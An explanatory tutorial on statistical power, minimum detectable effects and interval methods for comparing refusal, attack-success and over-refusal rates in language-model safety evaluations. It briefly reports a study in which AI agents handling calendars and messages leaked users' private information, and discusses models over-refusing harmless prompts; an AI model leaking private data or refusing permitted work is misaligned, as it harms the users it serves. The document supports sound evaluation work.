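# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects for refusal rates and other yes-or-no safety measures

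## What does it mean to compare two refusal rates?

A refusal rate is the share of prompts in a set that a language model declines to answer. AI developers and outside researchers use refusal rates and similar measures to judge whether a model is fit for release, whether further training has weakened its safeguards, or which of two models is safer. Each judgement depends on a difference between two percentages. Each percentage comes from a limited number of prompts, so part of any observed difference is due to chance. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest real difference that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

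Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts. Its developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further on new data, and the fine-tuned model refuses 84 of 100. Did the fine-tuning damage the safeguards?

### Outcomes scored 0 or 1

A judge, usually another model and sometimes a person, scores each response 1 or 0. The rate is the average of those scores. Safety work commonly uses four such rates, and an increase in two of them is bad.

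| Measure | A response scores 1 when the model... | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | declines a harmful request | down |
| Attack success rate (harmful compliance) | gives harmful help | up |
| Harmless response rate | does not assist the harm, whether or not it refuses | down |
| Over-refusal rate | declines a harmless request | up |

*SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a cost-saving shortcut in running large models affects their safety, reports the attack success rate, which is the share of 472 requests for which a classifier labels the response harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the harmless response rate instead. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, lower than the 96.34% of the earlier Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1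 did better on over-refusal, with a rate of 0% compared with 0.09% for Opus 5.

Attack success does not always equal 100% minus the refusal rate. It does in the invented example, where refusal rates of 90% and 84% leave compliance rates of 10% and 16%, so the gap is 6 percentage points either way. Real judges often define attack success as something other than non-refusal. A response can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* reports that the team behind StrongREJECT, a test of attacks on model safeguards, found that simple non-refusal checks overstate attack success for this reason. A response can also include a refusal and still be flagged by a judge. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 declining to name an injection dose and then giving specific details on how to make an injection safer, a pattern that Anthropic's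 deliberately conservative grading flagged.

Harmless prompts belong in the comparison because, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the 25-model comparison that accompanied OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful, models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.878, by the essay's account). So a rise in refusals of harmful prompts may only mean that the model now refuses more of everything.

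Even scoring an answer as 0 or 1 involves decisions. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts an empty answer as a refusal and excludes from the rate any answer that receives no verdict. The first rule affected only nine answers in that paper, all from one model, but on a set of 100 prompts, nine answers would be more than the gap in the example.

### How far a rate moves by chance

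Suppose the model refuses a randomly chosen harmful prompt with probability p. The score is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its mean is p. A score of 1 lies 1 − p above the mean, and a score of 0 lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.5, and shrinks towards both ends, falling to 0.30 at a rate of 90%, about 0.10 at 99%, and zero at 100%. Unlike the average of most measurements, the rate completely determines the spread. The formula is also symmetric, so a refusal rate of 90% and a compliance rate of 10% have the same chance error.

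For n independent prompts, the variances of the scores add up to n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total score by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². What remains is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the rate:

standard error of one rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because p is unknown, we use the observed rate in its place. The original model's 90% has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/100), or 3.0 points, and the successor's 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

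Now take the difference. Suppose that each model received its own random draw of 100 prompts. (Most evaluations give both models the same prompts, which usually makes the comparison more precise; a later section deals with that.) An unlucky draw in either arm can widen or narrow the gap, and independent errors add as variances, so

standard error of a difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

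For rates of 90% and 84%, this comes to √(0.0009 + 0.001344), or 4.7 points. The gap is noisier than either rate, and its typical chance error is nearly as large as the 6-point gap itself.

Even when the developer holds the prompts fixed, some of the chance in a refusal rate comes from how they were chosen, since another 100 would have included more or fewer that the model is less likely to refuse. The rest comes from the answers, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. With one answer per prompt, p(1 − p)/n covers both sources. Setting the randomness to zero does not quite remove the second. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged model the same 200 maths problems twice at that setting, and 8% of the verdicts flipped between right and wrong. When they sent the requests one at a time, 2% still flipped.

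### Testing the six-point gap

The usual test starts from the null hypothesis that both models have the same underlying refusal rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 174 refusals in 200, or 87%. If both models have a true rate of 87% and each is tested on 100 prompts, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 4.8 points. The observed difference of 6 points is 1.26 standard errors. Under the normal curve, the probability of a difference at least that large in either direction is 21%, which is the p-value. The normal curve is an approximation because refusals come in whole numbers, and adding up the binomial probabilities directly gives about 25%. So if the developer had not fine-tuned the model and had repeated the comparison with fresh prompts, a gap of 6 points or more would appear about once in every four or five attempts.

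The p-value is a probability calculated on the assumption that the two models are equally safe. It is easy to misread as the probability that they are equally safe, but it does not measure how plausible that assumption was to begin with.

A significance level is the rate of false alarms the researcher will accept, meaning the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. At the customary 5% level, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. With 90 refusals in the first arm, 84 in the second would fall well short of that threshold, 81 would still fall short (1.81 standard errors), and 80 would just pass (1.98).

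That failure to reach significance is not very informative, because the test was unlikely to detect a drop of this size. Suppose the true rates are 90% and 84%. The observed gap would then vary around 6 points from one experiment to the next, and it would have to exceed roughly 9 points to count as significant. That happens about 24% of the time, so the design has 24% power against a 6-point drop, and the developer would miss a real deterioration about three times out of four. In the runs that did reach significance, the observed drop would typically be 9 points or more, which overstates the true drop of 6.

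Running the calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the smallest difference that an experiment can "reliably distinguish from noise". For a baseline of 90%, 100 prompts per arm, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the MDE is about 15 percentage points (the next section derives the formula). The successor's true refusal rate would therefore have to fall to about 75% for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The MDE is a true difference, and a smaller observed difference can still be statistically significant, as it is with 90 refusals against 80.

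Small tests also produce false alarms that look serious. Xu and colleagues report that an underpowered refusal probe in their own experiments would have led them to conclude that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate by 10 points. The remedy was to work out the probe's size beforehand, which cost them two dollars.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true difference rather than a yes-or-no answer. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, which here gives 6 ± 9.3 points. The successor's true refusal rate might be anywhere from 15.3 points lower to 3.3 points higher than the original's. The 95% means that, over many repeated experiments, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

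A reader of a safety comparison may want to know whether there is a difference, how large it is, or how large it could be. In the example, the data do not establish a difference. The best single estimate is still a drop of 6 points, even though the test was non-significant, and a drop of 15 points is also compatible with the data. Someone deciding whether to release the successor probably cares most about how large the drop could be, but published summaries often address only whether there is a difference. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls its election integrity results slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". A reader can learn from this that chance could account for the drop, but not how large a drop the test could have missed. A later section explains what a null result does rule out.

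More prompts make all three answers more precise, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. With the same two percentages and 400 prompts per arm, the standard error halves to 2.4 points and the interval runs from a drop of 1.4 points to a drop of 10.6. With 1,000 per arm, it runs from 3.1 to 8.9, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation for the 6-point gap, as it was with 100.

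### What the prompts stand for

All of this treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. Miller supposes that the questions in an evaluation are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The standard error measures how far the observed rate is likely to be from the rate over that super-population.

A gap of six refusals would have no sampling error if both models had answered the same 100 prompts, each model always responded the same way to a given prompt, and nobody cared about any other prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals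 for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for which questions happened to end up in the set. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Safety evaluations nearly always need the wider target, because no one will deploy a model to answer the same 100 prompts again. But the super-population is an assumption, and a generous one for most safety prompt sets. People write the prompts or have a model generate them, then filter them by hand or with classifiers, rather than drawing them at random from the requests that users will send. A larger set built in the same way has a smaller standard error but the same bias. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore lists having enough prompts and having prompts that represent deployment as separate requirements.

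Kaur adds that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester elicits the behaviour and on the rule for scoring it. Fable 5.1, for example, had a harmless response rate of 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The weights were the same, yet the gap of almost 5 points is close to the one that fine-tuning appeared to cause in the invented example. If the 200 prompts in that example were single requests in English, the tester would need other prompts to learn how the successor behaves in Hindi or twenty turns into a conversation.

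## How is the smallest detectable change in a refusal rate computed?

With 100 prompts per model, the developer could expect to detect a fall from 90% only if it was at least about 15 points. That figure comes from the two-proportion z-test, the standard test of whether two independent groups have the same underlying rate. Computing the minimum detectable effect means first finding how large an observed gap must be to reach significance, then finding how large the true gap must be for the observed gap to reach that size 80% of the time.

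### The test and its two standard errors

Call the true refusal rates p₁ and p₂, write q for 1 − p, and give each arm n prompts. The estimate of the shared rate from both arms together is what LibreTexts' *Testing For Two Proportions* calls the pooled proportion. With arms of equal size it is the average, p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2, and the standard error of the difference under the null hypothesis is

SE₀ = √(2p̄q̄/n)

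An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × SE₀ in either direction.

Power concerns the case where the rates really differ. There is then no shared rate to pool, so the standard error is the one for two separate rates:

SE₁ = √((p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/n)

These two standard errors give the developer's test its 24% power to detect a fall from 90% to 84%. SE₀ is 4.76 points, so a measured drop must reach 1.96 × 4.76 = 9.3 points to be statistically significant. SE₁ is 4.74 points, so that threshold is 0.70 standard errors above the true drop of 6 points, and 24% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.70 standard errors above its mean.

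*The POWER Procedure*, from the manual for the commercial statistics package SAS, uses the same pair of standard errors. It also counts the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction toward power, here a significant rise when the true change is a fall. R leaves that chance out by default, as Dalgaard explains in *Power Calculations for Two-Sample Test for Proportions*. In the example, that chance is less than one in a thousand, so the two programs give practically the same result.

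A few hundred prompts per group can leave little power to detect a five-point change in a refusal rate. UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests* calculates a power of 0.28 for distinguishing rates of 30% and 25% with 300 observations per group. The formulas give the same result when "yes" and "no" are swapped, so the power is also 0.28 for refusal rates of 75% and 70%.

### How many prompts a given difference needs

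For 80% power, the bar must sit low enough that 80% of the observed gaps land above it. On a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below the centre. So the true difference d has to equal the height of the bar plus that margin:

d = 1.96 × SE₀ + 0.842 × SE₁

Both standard errors contain 1/√n. Taking it out as a common factor, squaring and rearranging gives the number of prompts per arm:

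n = [z(α/2) × √(2p̄q̄) + z(β) × √(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z(β) is 0.842 for 80% power. For 90% against 84%, the first term in the bracket is 0.932 and the second is 0.399. The square of their sum is 1.771, and dividing that by 0.06² shows that the developer, who had 100 prompts per arm, needed 492.

The formula rests on the normal curve, so it is worth checking against something that does not. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* did this for accuracies of 85% and 87%. The formula called for 4,724 items per model, and in 40,000 simulated experiments of that size the test reached significance 80.2% of the time. (Near 0% and 100%, or with few prompts, the agreement is worse; the next section deals with that.)

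The difference the test should detect is the hard input to choose. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) call it the minimal clinically relevant difference in *Statistical primer*, written for surgeons who plan clinical trials, and insist that the statistician cannot supply it. For a safety test, the equivalent is the smallest deterioration that would change the decision to release. If a developer would release a model after a 3-point fall in its refusal rate but not after a 6-point fall, the test should be large enough to detect a 6-point fall.

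Hickey and colleagues also recommend enlarging the sample for expected losses by dividing n by the share of observations expected to remain usable. If 5% of responses are likely to end without a usable verdict, because a request fails or the judge returns nothing readable, n rises from 492 to 518. The larger sample makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct the bias that results if harmful responses are more likely to go missing.

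### A shortcut, and what to put in it

The two square roots in the formula are usually close to each other. Treating them as equal lets the multipliers add up, 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and leaves a formula short enough for a pocket calculator:

MDE ≈ 2.80 × √(2pq/n)

People also use the simplified formula to find the sample size needed to detect a given difference. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses it to estimate that detecting a 5-point difference in success rates near 50% would take about 1,600 runs per arm. The full formula gives 1,565.

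The shortcut works that well when p is the average of the two rates. For 90% and 84%, the average is 87%, and the shortcut gives 493 prompts, compared with 492 from the exact formula. But someone planning a test usually knows only the baseline rate. Using the 90% baseline as p gives 393 prompts, a fifth too few.

Because the MDE formula divides by the square root of n, halving the MDE takes four times as many prompts. Sabr Research calculates that detecting a 2-point rise from 50% requires 9,806 items, while detecting a 1-point rise requires 39,240.

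When the baseline refusal rate isn't 50%, the increase in prompts needed to halve the detectable change depends on the direction of the change. From a baseline of 90%, detecting a fall of 15 points takes about 100 prompts per arm, and detecting a fall of 7.5 points takes about 330. Detecting a rise of 9 points also takes about 100, but detecting a rise of 4.5 points takes about 550. Four times as many prompts is a fair approximation in both directions.

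### Why a fall is harder to detect than a rise

With 100 prompts per arm and a baseline refusal rate of 90%, the shortcut gives an MDE of 11.9 points in either direction. An increase that large is impossible, because it would bring the refusal rate to 101.9%.

The full formula gives a minimum detectable fall of 15.0 points and a minimum detectable rise of 9.0. They differ because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is greatest at 50%. A fall to 75% increases the variance in the second arm, so the change has to be larger to be detected. At 99% the second arm has almost no variance, so a smaller change is enough.

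When a model is tested on harmful requests, the baseline refusal rate is normally high and the change that matters is a fall, which is harder to detect than a rise of the same size. With 100 prompts per arm, a test has 80% power to detect a rise from 90% to 99%, but only 44% power to detect a fall from 90% to 81%. Reporting the rate of harmful compliance instead does not help, because a fall in refusals from 90% to 75% is the same 15-point change as a rise in compliance from 10% to 25%.

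Published sample-size tables can hide the fact that a fall from a high baseline takes more items to detect than an equal gain. The table from Sabr Research covers only improvements, which makes sense for capability benchmarks. It lists 152 items for a 5-point gain from 95% to 100%. The same formula gives 435 items for a 5-point fall from 95%.

### Solving for the MDE

The full formula gives n when both rates are known. If we solve it for the MDE instead, p₂ appears on both sides, because the standard errors depend on it. We therefore solve it by iteration. Starting from the shortcut's fall of 11.9 points, we compute the two standard errors for rates of 90% and 78.1%, and the right-hand side comes to 14.4 points. Repeating the calculation with 14.4 gives 14.9, and after a few more rounds the result settles at 15.0 points.

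A rise of 11.9 points from 90% would exceed 100%, so it is easier to find the smallest detectable rise by repeatedly halving the interval between 90% and 100%. With 100 prompts per arm, power is 27% when the second arm's true rate is 95%, 59% at 97.5%, 77% at 98.75% and 85% at 99.4%. Power reaches 80% at a true rate of 99.0%.

R's function does the search automatically, but Dalgaard notes that when it computes one of the two rates, it assumes that the first is smaller than the second. A developer who enters a baseline refusal rate of 0.90 as the first rate, with 100 prompts, therefore gets 0.99, the answer for an improvement. To get the answer for a deterioration, the developer can enter 0.90 as the second rate and leave the first blank, which gives 0.75.

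Sometimes there is no solution. In Dalgaard's example, with 30 observations per group and a baseline of 90%, even a perfect score in the second group gives less than 80% power. Reaching 80% power with a perfect score takes at least 74 observations per group.

The table gives the MDE in percentage points, computed from the full formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. A dash means that the test would have less than 80% power to detect even a rise to 100%.

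| Prompts per arm | 50%, either way | 90%, fall | 90%, rise | 98%, fall | 98%, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.7 | 22.7 | – | 17.0 | – |
| 100 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 200 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 6.1 | – |
| 500 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The same columns apply to attack success rates, where the baseline is low and a rise is bad, because a rise from 2% has the same MDE as a fall from 98%.

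The detectable changes in the columns for 98% are small in percentage points but large relative to the 2% baseline rate of harmful compliance. With 200 prompts per arm, a fall of 6.1 points in the refusal rate means that harmful compliance rises from 2% to about 8%. If a model became three times as likely to help with a harmful request, the test would still miss the change more than one time in five. Even 1,000 prompts per arm are only enough to detect roughly a doubling. A test with fewer than 388 prompts per arm cannot demonstrate an improvement on a 98% baseline.

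Which column applies depends on the baseline rate, which the developer may not know yet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises running the power analysis before commissioning an evaluation, using the variance from a pilot and adding a margin for the pilot's own uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, the pilot only has to estimate the rate, since the rate determines the variance, but the margin is still necessary. A small pilot can easily give a rate of 98% when the true rate is 90%. With 500 prompts per arm, the smallest detectable fall is then 5.9 points instead of the planned 3.3.

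### What happens below the MDE

An observed gap can be significant and still be smaller than the MDE, as the gap between 90 and 80 refusals was, so the values in the table are not cut-offs for significance. Sabr Research is too strict when it describes any reported gap below the MDE as "within the noise band".

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of reported improvements in video question answering, more carefully describes effects below the MDE as "not undetectable, only more often missed than found". This is still slightly overstated, because a test detects differences just below the MDE more often than it misses them. It has about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference equal to its significance threshold, which is about 70% of the MDE (1.96/2.80), and a better chance of detecting larger ones. With 100 prompts per arm and a baseline of 90%, a test would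 detect a fall of about 10 points half the time.

### Choices that move the answer

Every figure so far assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. These are conventions, and a developer may have good reason to depart from them. The table shows the effect of doing so for a fall from 90%.

| Design | MDE with 100 prompts per arm | Prompts per arm for a 15-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, 80% power | 15.0 points | 100 |
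| One-sided, 80% power | 13.0 points | 79 |
| Two-sided, 90% power | 17.8 points | 133 |
| Two-sided, 95% power | 20.1 points | 164 |
| Two-sided, 80% power, one of ten tests | 20.6 points | 170 |
| Two-sided, 95% power, one of ten tests | 26.0 points | 251 |

A one-sided test looks for a change in one direction only. It puts the whole 5% allowance for false alarms on that side, so the threshold drops from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors. Testing only for a fall is often reasonable for a release decision, since refusing more bomb-making requests is no reason to hold a model back. But such a test cannot detect a rise, however large, and a large rise may be a symptom of over-refusal. The developer also has to choose the test before seeing the data. A developer who sees a fall, then switches to a one-sided test and halves the p-value, has in effect run a test with a 10% false-alarm rate.

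The case for higher power is stronger in safety work than in most fields. Under the usual settings, a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and misses a real change of the planned size 20% of the time. These settings make sense if a false alarm is the worse mistake. But when the test checks whether safeguards have been damaged, a false alarm leads to a rerun with more prompts, while a miss may lead to the damaged model being used. Raising power to 95% makes the two error rates equal and increases the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.60. By the shortcut, this raises the MDE by 29%. The full formula gives 34% for a fall from 90%, because the larger fall ends closer to 50%, where measured rates vary most.

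Safety reports usually make several comparisons, breaking refusals down by type of harm, language or attack, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten uses a 0.5% level. The threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors and the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.65, which raises the MDE by about 30% (37% for the fall from 90%).

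Each additional test raises the MDE by less than the one before. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for influences on models' decisions that the models do not mention, corrects for testing between 30 and 190 concepts per model. By the shortcut, correcting for 30 tests raises the MDE by 42%, and correcting for 190 raises it by 60%. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models in 666 pairs. At a sample of 100, its correction raises the MDE by 71%, from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. That study used a different test on a continuous score, but the multiplier works the same way.

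Splitting the prompts into categories raises the smallest detectable change more than the correction for multiple comparisons does. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 prompts per arm into ten harm categories of 100 each. If the refusal rate starts at 90%, the smallest detectable fall is 4.1 points for the whole set, 15.0 points for a single category, and 20.6 points for a single category after the correction. A category breakdown of a set this size can therefore reliably detect only large falls.

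One way to avoid this problem is to decide in advance which comparisons to test. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol for language models, runs its confirmatory tests on whole measurement axes and reports results for single domains with intervals but no tests. It also increased the refusal axis from 30 pairs of prompts to 50 because its power analysis (for a paired design, which a later section covers) showed that 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant one-sidedness.

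### Two published power analyses, recomputed

Few safety papers report an MDE. Two from 2026 do, with enough detail for a reader to check the calculation, and both get a factor of √2 wrong.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents that operate a user's calendar, messages and to-do lists. Each agent faced 117 scenarios, and the outcome was whether it shared private information that did not belong in the message, such as a medical appointment in a status update to a manager. For a two-sided two-proportion z-test at 80% power, the paper gives an MDE of 11.7 points at n = 117. For a follow-up study with 50 scenarios, it gives 17.2 points.

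The paper elsewhere uses 65% as its leakage rate with no defence. At that baseline and with 117 scenarios per agent, the full formula gives a smallest detectable rise of about 16 percentage points and a smallest detectable fall of about 18. With 50 scenarios per agent, the rise is about 23 points and the fall about 28.

The paper's intermediate values show that the gap comes from a missing factor of 2 in the variance. The paper first computes the MDE as Cohen's h, a difference between rates on a transformed scale (defined in a later section), and then converts it to percentage points. On that scale, each observed rate has a variance of about 1/n, so the difference between two observed rates has a variance of about 2/n. The MDE should therefore be 2.80 × √(2/n), which is 0.366 for n = 117. The paper gives 0.259, which is 2.80/√117, and its value for n = 50 also omits the factor of 2. The formula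 without that factor is correct for comparing one sample with a fixed, known rate.

Confusing two software functions would produce exactly these numbers, though the paper does not describe the calculation. The *pwr vignette*, a guide to a popular R package for power analysis, lists separate functions with nearly the same name for one-sample and two-sample proportion tests. R Documentation's *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* defines n in the two-sample function as the number of observations per sample. Goel and Gurevych would have needed 234 scenarios per agent to detect the 11.7-point difference.

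No plausible correction would overturn the paper's main finding, because the least leaky agent leaked in 14% of scenarios and the leakiest in 98%, a gap of 84 points. Corrections matter more for the closer comparisons. The paper reports 99.7% power for the rise in Claude Opus 4.7's leakage from 14% to 43% when the agent worked through a real interface. With the missing factor restored, 50 scenarios per arm would give 91%. But the 43% is 6 leaks in 14 runs, since most runs ended before the agent had done enough to count, and the 14% comes from about 115 runs. Treated as independent groups of those sizes, they give a power of roughly 65%. The paper does warn that these denominators are small. All the agents faced the same scenarios, so a paired test might detect smaller differences than the two-sample figures here, but the paper specifies the two-proportion test.

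Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories sway language models that have to apply fixed rules. Eight models decided loan applications, grade appeals and triage cases, each of which came with either a moving personal narrative or a neutral passage of similar length. The paper gives an MDE of 44 points for a single condition with 20 repeats. For the full data set it gives 2.2 points, but the caption of a graph of power curves gives 1.6.

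The paper's figure of 44 points is slightly too high. The shortcut gives 42 points at the average approval rate of 35.4% that the paper uses. It gives 44 at 50%, the worst case, so the paper probably used the worst-case rate in one place and the observed rate in another. Either way, 20 repeats could detect only a very large change, as the paper acknowledges. It bases its case for "no effect" on the pooled data and a Bayesian analysis.

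The MDE estimates of 2.2 and 1.6 points differ because of what n counts. The shortcut gives 1.6 points with all 14,618 responses as the number per arm, and 2.2 points with half of them, 7,309. The paper's design allowed at most 1,080 responses per model in each condition, but the column that adds up to 14,618 has as many as 1,929 for one model. The total must therefore cover both conditions, so 2.2 points is correct.

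As a second check, readers can calculate the MDE from any 95% confidence interval a paper reports. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate and the MDE is 2.80 standard errors, so the MDE is about 1.43 times half the interval's width. Chun and Elkins report an interval from −1.7 to +1.4 points. Half its width is 1.55 points, which gives an MDE of about 2.2 points.

The same confusion could arise with standard software, because SAS's formulas use N, the total across both groups, while R uses the number in each group. A developer who mistakes a SAS total for a per-group figure collects twice as many prompts as needed. One who mistakes R's per-group figure for a total collects only half as many as needed, which reduces power from the planned 80% to about 51%.

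The formulas in this section assume that responses are independent. These 14,618 responses are not, because they come from nine basic cases, reworded and repeated across eight models.

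## When do the usual formulas fail?

The formulas so far also assume that the observed refusal rate is normally distributed. This approximation is good only when a test produces many refusals and many compliant answers. Either outcome can be rare if the test set is small or the model nearly always responds the same way, and safety tests often have both problems. For example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful prompts will comply with about one in a set of 100, which is too few for the normal approximation to be accurate.

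### A standard error of zero

If a model refuses all 100 prompts, the ordinary standard error is √(1 × 0/100), which is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval leaves out real uncertainty, because a model with a true refusal rate of 99% would refuse all 100 prompts 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a model with a true rate of 97% would do so 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates chance error by resampling the observed answers, also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains only refusals. If the model complies with one, two or three of the prompts, the ordinary interval has some width but extends past 100%.

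Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the normal curve for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of answers to 3 questions, and did the same for 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed intervals for each set by several methods and recorded the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true rate. At 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval's coverage was only 92.5%.

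The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, most of which are far from 0% and 100%, and it can be much larger near those extremes. Adding up binomial probabilities gives the coverage at any particular rate. With 100 prompts, the ordinary interval has 93% coverage if the true refusal rate is 90%, 87% if it is 98%, and only 63% if it is 99%. Nearly all of the misses at 99% are runs with no compliant answers, where the interval has zero width.

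Adding prompts can make the ordinary 95% interval's coverage worse. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls this coverage "chaotic" and warns against the textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use. If a model gives harmful help on 0.5% of requests, the interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 prompts but 79% with 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 prompts, the interval around a single harmful response ends just below 0.5%, and testers see exactly one harmful response 15% of the time. Several hundred prompts can therefore still be too few. The expected count of the rarer outcome, which is only about three here, is a better guide than the number of prompts.

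### Intervals that hold up near 100%

The ordinary interval collapses because it takes its standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, takes it from each candidate for the true rate instead. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

Solving this quadratic for p gives the two ends of the interval. When the model refuses everything, p̂ is 1 and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 1.96²), or 96.3% for 100 prompts. A true rate of 96.3% has a standard error of 1.9 points, so 100% is exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. For other results, the centre of the interval is the refusal rate after adding 1.92 refusals and 1.92 compliant answers to the data. With 90 refusals in 100, the centre is 88.5%.

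The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true refusal rate at which a model would refuse the observed number of prompts or more 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would refuse the observed number or fewer 2.5% of the time. If the model refuses all 100 prompts, the upper end is 100% and the lower end solves p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 96.4%. Whatever the true rate is, the method produces an interval that contains it at least 95% of the time. Because refusals come in whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95%, and the interval is wider than necessary.

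A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and k refusals in n prompts, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many readers wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

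| Method | 90 of 100 refused | 100 of 100 refused | Coverage at a true rate of 99%, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1–95.9% | 100–100% | 63% |
| Wilson | 82.6–94.5% | 96.3–100% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 82.4–95.1% | 96.4–100% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 82.5–94.4% | 96.4–99.97% | 92% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Both stayed close to the intended coverage at all four sizes in their simulation, take only a line or two of code, and are narrower than Clopper-Pearson. The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. The Wilson interval did well without this advantage. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did no worse than the ordinary one. However,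 the last column of the table shows that neither method guarantees 95% coverage at every true rate, so Clopper-Pearson is safer when a claim depends on that guarantee.

The choice of prior matters most when the rare outcome never occurs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers in that case. After 0 harmful responses in 100, a uniform prior puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, which Brown and colleagues recommend for small samples, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and puts the bound at 1.9%. The uniform prior is a poor starting point for a rare behaviour because it implies an expected harm rate of 50% before the test. Even after 100 harmless responses, the expected rate is 1 in 102, which implies nearly 10,000 harmful answers in a million requests.

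### Comparing two models on a few prompts

Small samples cause similar problems when we compare two models. Suppose we give a model and its fine-tuned successor ten harmful prompts each. The original refuses all ten and the successor refuses six. The two-proportion z-test gives a p-value of 0.025, but it uses a normal curve to approximate counts that can only run from 0 to 10.

Fisher's exact test avoids the curve by taking the totals as given, here 20 responses of which four comply. If the two models are equally safe, the four compliant responses are equally likely to be any four of the 20. There are 4,845 ways to pick four responses from 20, and 210 of them pick all four from the successor's ten, so the probability of that split is 4.3%. The opposite split, with all four from the original, is equally likely and equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087.

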